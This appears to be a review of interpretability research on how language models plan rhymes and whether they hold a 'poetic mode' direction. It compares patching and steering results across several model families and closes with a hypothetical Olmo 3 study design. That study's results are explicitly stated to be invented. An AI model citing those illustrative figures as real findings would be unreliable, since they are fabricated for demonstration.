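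This is good evidence of planning, but only for some poems in one model. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the other poems, the transcoder may have missed these features, or the model may not always plan. Jacopin (2026) notes in *Planning or Improvisation?* that Lindsey and colleagues did not report how strongly they steered the model. The model's weights are private, so later researchers have had to look for the effect in other models.

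### Readable in many models, used in one

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, studied 14 open models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. They gave each model the first lines of 1,200 couplets and had it write the second. They trained linear probes to predict the rhyme word from the activation at the line break, an average of eight tokens earlier. On ordinary text, probes looking eight tokens ahead did no better than a guess based on word frequencies. On couplets, in the largest model of each family, probes predicted the rhyme word clearly better from the line break than from the token after it. In Gemma-3, this gap in accuracy grew from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion.

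To find out whether the models used this information, Ma and Rui patched activations between pairs of prompts whose first lines ended differently, for example in "fright" and "fear". They copied activations from the "fear" run into the "fright" run, either at the last word or at the line break, and counted how often the new line rhymed with "fear". These are the results for four of the models when they patched every layer at once:

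| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

In Gemma-3-27B, patching only layer 33 at the line break changed the rhyme 63% of the time, the highest rate for any single layer. In the other 13 models, patching every layer at the line break changed the rhyme at most 7% of the time.

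In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, a probe can predict the coming rhyme from the activation at the line break, but changing that activation has almost no effect on the rhyme. This is probably because attention copies information about the first line's rhyme word to the line break, while the tokens of the second line get the same information directly from that word.

However, calling the information at the line break unused may be slightly too strong. The original rhyme word was still in the prompt when Ma and Rui patched the line break, and its signal may have outweighed the patched one. The model could still use the copy at the line break if it had no access to the rhyme word.

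### Five attention heads

In Gemma-3-27B, control over the rhyme moves from the last word to the line break. Patching the last word works well in the early layers, but its effect drops sharply around layer 30, just as patching the line break starts to work. Ma and Rui traced this shift to a few attention heads, the units that move information between tokens.

They ranked the heads in layers 27 to 45 by how much the line break attended to the last word. Three heads attended to almost nothing else. Then they tested the route from the last word through the heads to the line break in two steps:

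1. Run the "fright" prompt, but replace the activation at the last word with the one from the "fear" run. Record what each head then writes to the line break.
2. Run the unchanged "fright" prompt, but insert the recorded outputs of the chosen heads at the line break.

With the top five heads, all in layers 28 and 30, the new line rhymed with "fear" 57% of the time, compared with 63% when Ma and Rui replaced the whole activation at the best layer. Random sets of heads had no effect. Including more heads lowered the rate to 47% for ten and 32% for fifteen.

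The exact percentages are uncertain because they come from only five pairs of prompts. At layer 33, success ranged from 40% to 90% depending on the pair, and Ma and Rui used the same pairs to choose the best layer and number of heads. The difference between the models looks reliable, though, because Ma and Rui also ran a much larger steering experiment with ten rhyme sounds. Steering at the line break changed the rhyme 85% to 95% of the time in layers 30 to 40 of Gemma-3-27B, and hardly ever in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B.

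### Is the line written towards the rhyme?

Changing the rhyme by patching the activation at a line's last word is weak evidence of planning. In early layers, that activation mostly represents the word itself, so replacing it is much like editing the prompt. A model that improvised every rhyme would also rhyme with the new word. The words between the patched word and the rhyme provide better evidence.

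In *What's the Plan?* (2026), Maar, Paperno and colleagues tested rhyming in 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's activations over first lines with each of two rhyme sounds, then added the difference between the two averages at a single token. Adding it at the first line's last word changed the rhyme in every model, though less reliably in the weakest ones. Adding it at the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

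Steering also changed the middle of the line. After a first line ending in "wing", Gemma 2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards words such as "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

Maar and colleagues tested whether such lines prepare for their rhymes by removing the first line and the last word of the second, so that the rhyme word was no longer visible, and asking each model to fill in the missing word. All 23 models still produced the right rhyme sound more often than chance. Lines written under steering led to the new sound about as often as ordinary lines led to the original one.

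In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) found less preparation in Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. They steered features for rhyme sounds at the end of the first line, and the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. That is a fairly high rate, since even the 14-billion-parameter model normally rhymed only 60% of the time. Hanna and Ameisen then removed the last word from the original lines and from lines written under steering, and had the models complete both while still being steered. The models reached the new rhyme equally often in both cases, so the different words in the steered lines did not make it easier to reach.

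The analysis suggests that the model starts the second line with little planning. As the line nears its end, features labeled "near end of a line of poetry" become active and make the model attend to the end of the first line. This gives it the rhyme sound in time to choose the last word.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Maar and colleagues removed only the last word, so a model could pass their test by preparing one or two words ahead. "Bathed in a golden" leads naturally to "light", but the model might not have settled on a rhyme until "bathed". In a small minority of couplets, Hanna and Ameisen also found short-range planning, such as a feature for "night" that became active before the model wrote "in the night". In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that accounted for most of the steering effect in four example couplets. Those heads attended to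 the end of the first line throughout the second, but usually affected the next word only near the end of the second line.

The plans in these open models also seem vaguer than those in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Maar and colleagues tried to steer the models to end a line in "night" rather than "light", or the reverse, but this changed the probability by at most 20% in Gemma 2 9B and 50% in Gemma 3 27B. The models may settle on a sound early and choose the word later.

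### An injected word that starts the line

Jacopin tested whether the Haiku result holds in four much smaller models, with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. In one experiment, Gemma 2 2B wrote the last line of a poem whose third line ended in "about". Jacopin injected a feature for "around" at the line break, as Lindsey and colleagues had done with "green". In 703 of 720 lines, across this and three similar poems, "around" became the first word. The steering strongly affected the next word but did not change the rhyme. A typical result was "Around the town, she went about."

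Among lines that did not contain "around", 17 ended in a word that rhymed with it without steering, and none did with steering. Counting all lines would have suggested a small success, with 38 rhymes with steering and 21 without, but some of those 38 lines just repeated "around", the injected word. The same mistake could easily happen with a poetic vector that inserts stock words such as "heart", if the score counts those words as signs of poetry.

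These features could have missed a plan stored in some other form. Jacopin therefore patched the whole activation at the line break, at every layer, between poems that differed only in the last word of the third line. In Gemma 2 2B, the next line took on the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 cases, compared with 4 of 1,260 without patching. Chance could explain that difference (p = 0.12), and the experiment was large enough to detect a success rate of 1.4%. The activations at the line break did differ between the poems, with cosine similarities as low as 0.925, so they contained some information about the rhyme word, but that information didn't control the rhyme. Llama 3.2 1B rhymed too rarely on this kind of poem for Jacopin to run the same test.

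The experiment also corrects Jacopin's earlier paper, *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026), which presented steering results in small models as a replication of the Haiku finding. Steering worked only at the token just before the rhyme, where random features also have their largest effects, so it could succeed there even if the model had no plan.

Small models have features for rhyme sounds, and the earlier paper attributes them to the amount of web poetry and nursery rhymes in the training data. This is plausible, but the direct evidence is limited. Putting the rhyme words in HTML bold tags raised the share of rhyming lines from 78% to 81%.

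### Scale, family or method?

Interventions at the line break redirect the rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, but do little or nothing in the other models. Jacopin's null result therefore agrees with most of the results from other open models.

Model size explains part of the pattern. Within Gemma 3, the effect appears somewhere between 12 and 27 billion parameters, and Hanna and Ameisen found that planning increased with size on several tasks. But size isn't enough on its own, because Llama-3.1-70B doesn't show the effect even though it is more than seven times as large as Gemma 2 9B.

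The open models with a strong effect all belong to the Gemma family, and Ma and Rui leave open what distinguishes Gemma-3-27B. Tokenization is at most part of the explanation. Gemma splits a comma and a line break into two tokens, while Qwen and Llama treat them as one, and a separate token might be a convenient place to store a rhyme. But the smaller Gemma-3 models also split them and don't use the line break.

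Differences in method matter too, especially for the comparison with Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues started from a word the model wrote and traced back the features that contributed to it. Jacopin looked for features whose output resembled rhyme words, which favours features that act on the next token. Patching doesn't depend on finding the right features, and it gave the same answer in Gemma 2 2B. Ma and Rui got the same pattern from patching and steering in their three largest models, so the choice between those two methods can't explain why Gemma-3-27B differs from the others.

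The choice of layer can change a steering result considerably. Jacopin tried difference-of-means steering at a fixed layer, 80% of the way through each model. It halved the share of rhyming lines in Llama 3.2 3B and raised it in Gemma 2 2B. Maar and colleagues had chosen the best layer for each model, and for the last word this was usually an early layer.

### Genre probes without poems

Genre is more like a mode than rhyme is, because it belongs to a whole passage. In *Beyond Tokens in Language Models*, Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers to identify a text's genre from its average activations in Mistral-7B. They scored the classifiers by F1, which combines the share of a genre's texts that the classifier finds with the share of its labels for that genre that are correct. A perfect score is 1.

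The best classifier reached 0.98 on texts that a version of the same model had written, and 0.71 on a collection of web pages. Neither dataset had a category for poems or lyrics. The model's texts covered instructions, explanations, speech, narrative and code, while the web pages included news, opinion and personal blogs. The results make it more plausible that Mistral-7B could represent poetry as a genre, but they don't show that it does.

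The only control was a copy of the model with random weights, which did worse. Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues take this as evidence that their classifiers don't rely on spurious correlations. But as with the line-break detector, surface cues such as brackets in code or numbered steps in instructions could produce the same result, and there was no baseline that used only the text.

*Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (2026) reports that a linear probe on a model's attention patterns distinguished poems from prose with 98.5% accuracy, but attributes this to the surface form of the prompts.

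### Neurons for Melville's prose

*Atomic Literary Styling* (Enkhbayar, 2025) looked for literary style in single neurons, the units inside a model's layers. The study ran GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019, on Herman Melville's story *Bartleby, the Scrivener* and on an imitation by GPT-4. Of 32,768 neurons in the later layers, 27,122 had significantly different average activations on the two texts. Some of the most distinctive neurons responded to short words such as "said" and "took", and others to clause boundaries.

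Enkhbayar then removed neurons while the model wrote, which should have weakened Melville's style if those neurons produced it. Removing five neurons lowered a score for literary style, but removing 50 raised it from 0.793 to 0.997. Enkhbayar concludes that neurons that respond to literary prose may interfere with writing it.

The general warning is sound and matches the rhyme results, but this experiment is weak evidence for it. The style score used only the share of short words, the length of sentences and the number of commas, so a damaged model could score well by writing long strings of short words. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for the largest difference between the two texts, with 1.4 standard deviations in the body and 3.12 in a table.

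Memorisation is another possible explanation. Given the opening of *Bartleby*, the model without any intervention wrote something very close to Melville's next sentence, so some of the neurons may have been responding to a familiar story. Even without these problems, the experiment wouldn't reveal much about verse, because it used prose by one author.

### From a rhyme plan to a poetic mode

A rhyme plan represents particular content at a particular place, such as "the next line ends in *-ight*" at a line break, whereas a poetic mode would be the same for every rhyme and would also be present in free verse. Lindsey and colleagues' features for planned words don't seem specific to poetry. The "green" feature, for example, is an ordinary feature for the word "green".

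The rhyme experiments could hardly have found a poetic mode, because both sides of each comparison were verse. Suppose that the activation at the line break is the sum of a poetic mode **p**, a rhyme sound **r**, and other content that averages out. The vector that Maar and colleagues would use to change *-ing* rhymes to *-ight* rhymes is then

(**p** + **r**_ight) − (**p** + **r**_ing) = **r**_ight − **r**_ing.

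The mode cancels, whether or not the model has one. Patching between two couplets leaves it unchanged for the same reason.

Comparing couplets with prose would keep **p**, but would also pick up anything that the rhyme vectors share, such as "a rhyme is due".

Some results suggest that models represent more about verse than the next rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen found features for the end of a line of poetry that aren't tied to any one sound, and their interventions showed that these features influence when the model ends a line. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues found a feature for *-ight* rhymes that was active on the line break after the first line of a couplet but not after the second, where no rhyme is due. The model therefore seems to track its position in the couplet. But these features are active only at certain points and concern the form of the verse. They could be separate mechanisms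 that don't need an overall mode to coordinate them.

The mechanism for planning rhymes is also more specialized than a general planning mechanism. In Gemma 2 9B, the attention heads that carried the rhyme contributed little when the model planned the answer to a question.

The absence of a rhyme plan isn't evidence against a poetic mode either. Qwen3-32B could process a whole poem as verse, in a way that affects the poem's imagery and rhythm, and still select each rhyme only at the end of the line.

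## What would a complete test of a poetic direction look like?

None of the experiments so far combines all the controls needed to test for a poetic direction, but a few people could run a study that does, using a single open model. The study below is hypothetical, and **all of its results are invented** to show how to interpret each outcome.

### The claim and what would refute it

The study uses the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Olmo 3. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues released all of the model's training data with it (*Olmo 3*, 2025), so the study's researchers can check which poems it has seen. The model has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers (*Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, 2026). Gemma 2 9B plans rhymes and might be more likely to have a poetic mode, but its training data isn't public.

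The claim is:

> In layers 12 to 20 of Olmo 3 7B Instruct, activations lie further along one direction when the model treats an English passage as a poem, whatever the passage's subject, layout and vocabulary. The model uses this direction when it reads and writes poems.

Here, "treats as a poem" means that calling the passage a poem makes the model give more probability to words that echo earlier sounds, as Jakobson's account suggests. For example, after "The harbour was dark and", calling the passage a poem should make "stark" more likely relative to "bleak".

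The claim is false if the projection mainly follows line breaks or vocabulary, if it stays the same when only the label changes, or if it fails on unseen forms of poetry. It is also false if changing the projection affects the model's output no more than control vectors do.

### Materials

| Material | Amount | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Passages in poetic and plain language, each in lines and as a paragraph | 200 passages, 800 texts | Language and layout |
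| Poems in office vocabulary, and notices with words such as "moon" and "silver" | 40 of each | Vocabulary |
| Essays about poetry, and essays about painting | 60 of each | Topic |
| Neutral passages under 12 framing labels | 100 passages, 1,200 texts | Treatment |
| Sonnets, ballads and haiku, each with matching prose | 50 pairs per form | Unseen forms |
| French poems with matching prose | 50 pairs | An unseen language |

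For the first row, forty people each write five passages of 60 to 100 words. Half of the people write in poetic language and half in plain language, and a model other than Olmo rewrites every passage in the other style. Because people write half of the poetic versions, at least that half should be free of models' stock images, such as "whispers lost in the breeze", an example from *Between Predictability and Randomness* (2025).

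The writers should compose continuous paragraphs, and a script should add the line breaks afterwards. *Isometric Lineation in English Texts* argues that composing in lines of equal length disturbs syntax and word choice, so a poem composed in lines could keep traces of the lines even after a script joins them into a paragraph. Composing in paragraphs rules out most traditional forms, so the main passages are closer to free verse and prose poems. The sonnets, ballads and haiku test whether the direction extends to metre and rhyme.

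The rewriting instructions can follow Devbunova, who told the rewriting model to add no commentary and not to mention that the text was a test. Here, the model should be told not to mention poetry. Devbunova also sorted the requests first and rewrote only those that suited the new format. Similarly, before running Olmo, the group should replace any passage whose meaning doesn't survive the rewriting.

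Six of the labels identify a neutral passage as a poem and six as something else, such as a recipe or a diary entry. Every label contains the word "poem", as in "This is a recipe, not a poem", and the order of the two genres varies. Each neutral passage ends just before a choice between words like "stark" and "bleak".

The French test is useful only if Olmo can read French. The group should first ask the model simple questions about the French prose and drop the test if the answers are poor.

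### Keeping out poems the model knows

Famous poems would also confound poetic processing with familiarity. A model's training data may contain hundreds of copies of a Shakespeare sonnet but no prose paraphrase of it, so a direction that separates the two might represent familiarity. A model continuing a famous poem may also reproduce memorized lines instead of composing new ones.

In *GhazalBench* (Kalhor and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly supplied the next line of a Shakespeare sonnet 96% of the time, compared with 6% for Gemma 3 27B. A low score doesn't show that the poems are unfamiliar, though. Gemma 3 27B completed only 0.2% of couplets by the Persian poet Hafez, but chose the right ending from three options 52% of the time, when guessing would give 33%. (Some of that gap may come from recognising which line fits the style or subject.)

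A model can also fail to recite a text that was in its training data. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (2024) cites evidence that models usually need repeated exposure to a text before they can reproduce it word for word. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) concludes that methods can't accurately detect whether a text was in the training data unless they search that data.

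New writing is the safest option, because a poem written after Olmo 3's release can't be in its training data. For the unseen forms, the group can also ask poets for unpublished work. *Characterizing Human-Likeness in AI Generated Poetry* (2026) collected 1,513 poems by 11 authors with their permission. Some came from private archives, but others came from social media and literary websites, so a poem collected with permission may still be one a model has seen.

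The group should search the training data for every poem that might have appeared online. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that finds exact matches between a model's output and its training data in about 4.5 seconds. The tool was built for earlier OLMo models but works for any model whose full training data is available.

The tool's matches can't continue past a line break, so the group has to search for each line separately. The tool also shows only the most distinctive matches, about one for every 20 tokens, so a complete check should query the underlying index directly. An exact search misses copies with altered spelling or punctuation, and short phrases will match by chance. One workable rule is to exclude a poem if any eight consecutive words from it appear in the data.

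If the training data isn't available, the poet's reputation is a rough guide to whether the model has memorised a poem. In *The Chatbot and the Canon*, D'Souza and Mimno (2023) asked ChatGPT for 240 poems and got 72 of them with their most successful prompt. They counted a poem as memorised if the number of single-character edits needed to correct the output was at most 30% of the poem's length. The best predictor of memorisation was whether the poet appeared in the 1983 edition of *The Norton Anthology of Poetry*.

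A recitation test is still a useful extra check, but the group should run it on Olmo's base version. Kalhor and Yaghoobzadeh found that the base version of Gemma 2 9B completed 20.6% of sonnet lines and the chat version completed 4.6%, although the two received different prompts.

Finally, the group can measure the effect of familiarity by adding 50 famous poems and 50 famous prose passages to the test. If famous prose scores well above new prose, the direction partly reflects familiarity.

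### How many passages and labels?

The effect of the labels is the hardest to detect, because the words of the passage don't change. Suppose that the group wants an 80% chance of showing that this effect is above a certain minimum when it really exceeds the minimum by 0.3 standard deviations. (The standard deviation here is that of the effect across passages.) With a 95% confidence interval, the number of passages needed is

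*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.3² ≈ 87,

so 100 neutral passages are enough.

For the main passages, the number of writers matters more. The group computes the direction from 20 writers and tests it on 100 passages by the other 20, five by each. If results for two passages by the same writer have a correlation of 0.3, the 100 passages provide as much information as 100 / (1 + 4 × 0.3), or about 45, independent ones. If five writers had written 20 passages each, the 100 passages would provide only as much information as about 15 independent ones.

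Using six labels of each kind is a compromise. If the labels vary as much as Noël's framings, a direction computed from the labelled passages would have a cosine of 0.83 with the part that all the labels share. The cosine would be 0.73 with three labels of each kind and 0.91 with twelve.

Most of the money will go to writers and raters, because the test needs little computing. Noël's main experiments, on ten models, took about six hours on one consumer graphics card, and processing the 2,600 texts here takes less time than that.

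### Decisions to make in advance

The group should publish its choices, with a date, before running Olmo on any of the test texts. Noël wrote down two predictions about additional model families before looking at the data, and one was right and the other was wrong. Readers could not have checked this if Noël had written the predictions afterwards.

- **Direction:** the average effect of poetic language across both layouts. The group uses the same vector for reading and steering.
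- **Layer:** layer 16, with layers 12 and 20 as checks. The group doesn't search for the best layer, because its position is unstable. When Noël resampled the test items, the best layer typically moved across 26% of a model's layers, which would be about eight of Olmo's 32.
- **Pooling:** the average over the passage's tokens, leaving out the label, line breaks and other whitespace.
- **Steering strength:** chosen on separate requests, and no larger than the average difference between poetic and plain passages.

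Whitespace can affect an average more than its frequency suggests. *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade As Depth Specialization* (2026) reports a difference between early and late layers in Gemma that was positive when averaged over all tokens but negative when whitespace, 2.7% of the tokens, was excluded. Since models such as Gemma 3 27B use the line break to plan rhymes, the group should analyse line breaks separately rather than ignore them.

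Each stage of the test also needs a pass mark. Projections are measured from the mean projection of plain paragraphs, in units of those projections' standard deviation.

| Stage | Measure | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | AUROC on the misleading vocabulary passages, minus that of the best text-only baseline | Above 0.1 |
| Unchanged by layout or topic | Effect of layout, and of topic, as a share of the effect of poetic language | Each below 25% |
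| Stable across labels | Average effect of calling a neutral passage a poem | Above 0.1 |
| Transferable | AUROC on each unseen form and on French | Each above 0.7 |
| Used | Effect on imagery and on word choice, minus that of each control | Each above 0 |

A stage passes if its whole 95% confidence interval is on the right side of the threshold, fails if the whole interval is on the wrong side, and is otherwise unresolved. The claim requires every stage to pass, so running five tests doesn't make a false claim more likely to be accepted.

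Without fixed thresholds, researchers can easily change their standards during a study. In the study of Melville's prose, Enkhbayar set a threshold of about 10⁻⁸ for each neuron to account for the large number of tests, but used a threshold of 0.05 for the reported count of significant neurons.

### The invented results, stage by stage

The direction passes the **readable** stage. On the misleading passages, it has an AUROC of 0.84 and the best text-only baseline has 0.41, a difference of 0.43 with an interval from 0.29 to 0.57. On ordinary paragraphs, word counts score higher than the direction (0.97 compared with 0.92), but this is not a failure, because the words in those paragraphs give the answer away.

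**Unchanged by layout or topic.** The average projections for the test passages are:

| | In lines | As a paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Poetic language | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Plain language | 0.2 | 0.0 |

Poetic language raises the score by an average of (2.2 + 2.0) / 2 = 2.1, and line breaks raise it by (0.4 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.3. The layout effect is 14% of the language effect, with an interval from 8% to 20%, which passes. Essays about poetry score only 0.1 higher than essays about painting, and the upper end of the interval for that difference is 22% of the language effect, which also passes.

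Calling a neutral passage a poem raises its projection onto the direction by 0.45, with an interval from 0.27 to 0.63. The effect is stable across labels, with a positive value for 33 of the 36 pairs. It is still 0.38 in the last quarter of the passage, as expected if the mode lasts. The label's effect is only about a fifth of the effect of poetic language, so the direction mostly measures the words themselves.

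The direction is **transferable**. It came only from passages without a regular form, yet its AUROC is 0.88 for sonnets, 0.90 for ballads, 0.82 for haiku and 0.81 for French. The interval for French, the lowest of these scores, runs from 0.73 to 0.89, which is still above chance (0.5). The model's activations for new free verse and older rhymed forms therefore have something in common.

To test whether the model uses the direction, the group asks it for 100 short descriptions, such as one of a bus station, while adding a vector to its activations. The vector has the same length in every condition. A script then removes the line breaks from the descriptions, and people rate the imagery from 1 to 7.

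| Vector added | Imagery | Answers in short lines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 1% |
| Poetic | 3.7 | 6% |
| Poetic vocabulary | 3.2 | 3% |
| Away from the Assistant | 3.1 | 2% |
| Layout | 2.5 | 88% |
| Random, a new one for each request | 2.4 | 1% |

The poetic vector beats its closest rival, poetic vocabulary, by 0.5 points, with an interval from 0.2 to 0.8. If the group had compared it only with the random vectors, the advantage would have looked like 1.3 points. Ablating the direction when the model writes poems on request lowers their imagery from 5.2 to 4.3, while answers to arithmetic questions stay the same. (Before scoring rhyme too, the group can test its script on the 203 poems in *POEMetric*, which come with annotations of their rhyme patterns.)

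The choice between "stark" and "bleak" links the direction to how the model reads the passage. Calling the passage a poem raises the log odds of the echoing word by 0.60. The rise shrinks to 0.36 when the group sets the projection onto the direction back to its value under the other labels, but only to 0.58 when the group does the same with a control direction of similar variance. The interval for the difference between these two reduced rises excludes zero.

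With these results, the claim passes every stage. But 60% of the labels' effect on word choice remains when the direction is removed, so we would conclude that Olmo uses this direction as only part of its poetic mode.

### What other results would mean

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Plain prose in lines scores higher than poetic language in a paragraph. | It is a layout direction. |
| The direction does well on ordinary passages but no better than word counts on the misleading ones, and labels have no effect. | It is a vocabulary direction. |
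| Essays about poetry score far above essays about painting. | The direction at least partly represents talk about poetry. |
| Labels raise the projection, but new poems without a label score no higher than prose. | The direction records that someone called the text a poem. |
| The direction reads poems, transfers to new forms and adds imagery when steered, but labels clearly have no effect. | The model detects and produces poetic devices. There is no evidence of a separate mode. |
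| The first four stages pass and labels change word choice, but steering and removal do no more than the controls. | The mode is represented, with no sign that the model uses this representation. |
| Each form has a direction that works well on that form but poorly on others, and the vectors add different devices. | There are several component directions. |
| Every stage passes. | The model uses a single direction that applies across the forms tested. |

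The conclusion about layout is more secure than "no sign of use" because it needs only the four averages. The second conclusion depends on interventions, which can fail even if the model uses the direction. The group should therefore check that the same steering code works for a concept such as sentiment before interpreting a null result.

### An unresolved result

Suppose instead that the direction passes every other stage, but the labels raise the projection by only 0.15, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.33, which includes the pass mark of 0.1. The increase might be small because the direction responds only to poetic devices, or because the model did not process most of the neutral passages as poems despite the labels.

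Adding neutral passages would narrow the interval but wouldn't distinguish these explanations. If the model accepts the label for 30% of passages, and the effect is 0.5 for those and zero for the rest, the average will be 0.15 however many passages the group adds.

For a complete test, the group would write 200 new passages that range from plain to fairly poetic. It could use half of the labels to find passages that the model treats as labeled, judging by whether the model continues them in verse. It would then measure the projection on those passages with the other half of the labels. Using the same labels for both steps could select passages where the projection was high by chance.

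If the labels change how the model continues the passages but not the projection, the direction represents devices rather than treatment. If the labels change both, the direction responds to treatment, and the original passages were too plain. If the labels rarely change the continuations, the experiment is inconclusive, and the group needs a different way to vary treatment, such as placing the passage in a collection of poems.

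### Legal and humorous writing

The same plan works for other modes, but each needs its own confounds and its own definition of treatment.

For legal writing, the layout is numbered clauses, the vocabulary includes words such as "hereinafter", and the topic control is a news report about a court case. A model that treats a passage as a contract should interpret it more strictly. We can label the sentence "The tenant may keep a dog or a cat" as part of either a lease or a friendly email, then ask whether the tenant may keep both, to see if the label changes the model's answer. Contracts, wills and statutes can serve as the separate forms. Memorisation is likely to be a bigger problem than it is for poetry, because standard clauses appear word for word in many documents.

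Humour has fewer layout cues but is harder to define as a mode. If the projection rises only at the punchline, the direction may represent surprise or the recognition of a joke. A humorous mode should already be active during the setup, so the group should measure the projection there and compare the same opening labelled as a comic monologue and as a witness statement. The jokes must be new, because the first few words of a memorised joke could be enough to identify it. Testing whether the direction transfers between puns, satire and parody would be demanding, because they may have little in common besides being funny.
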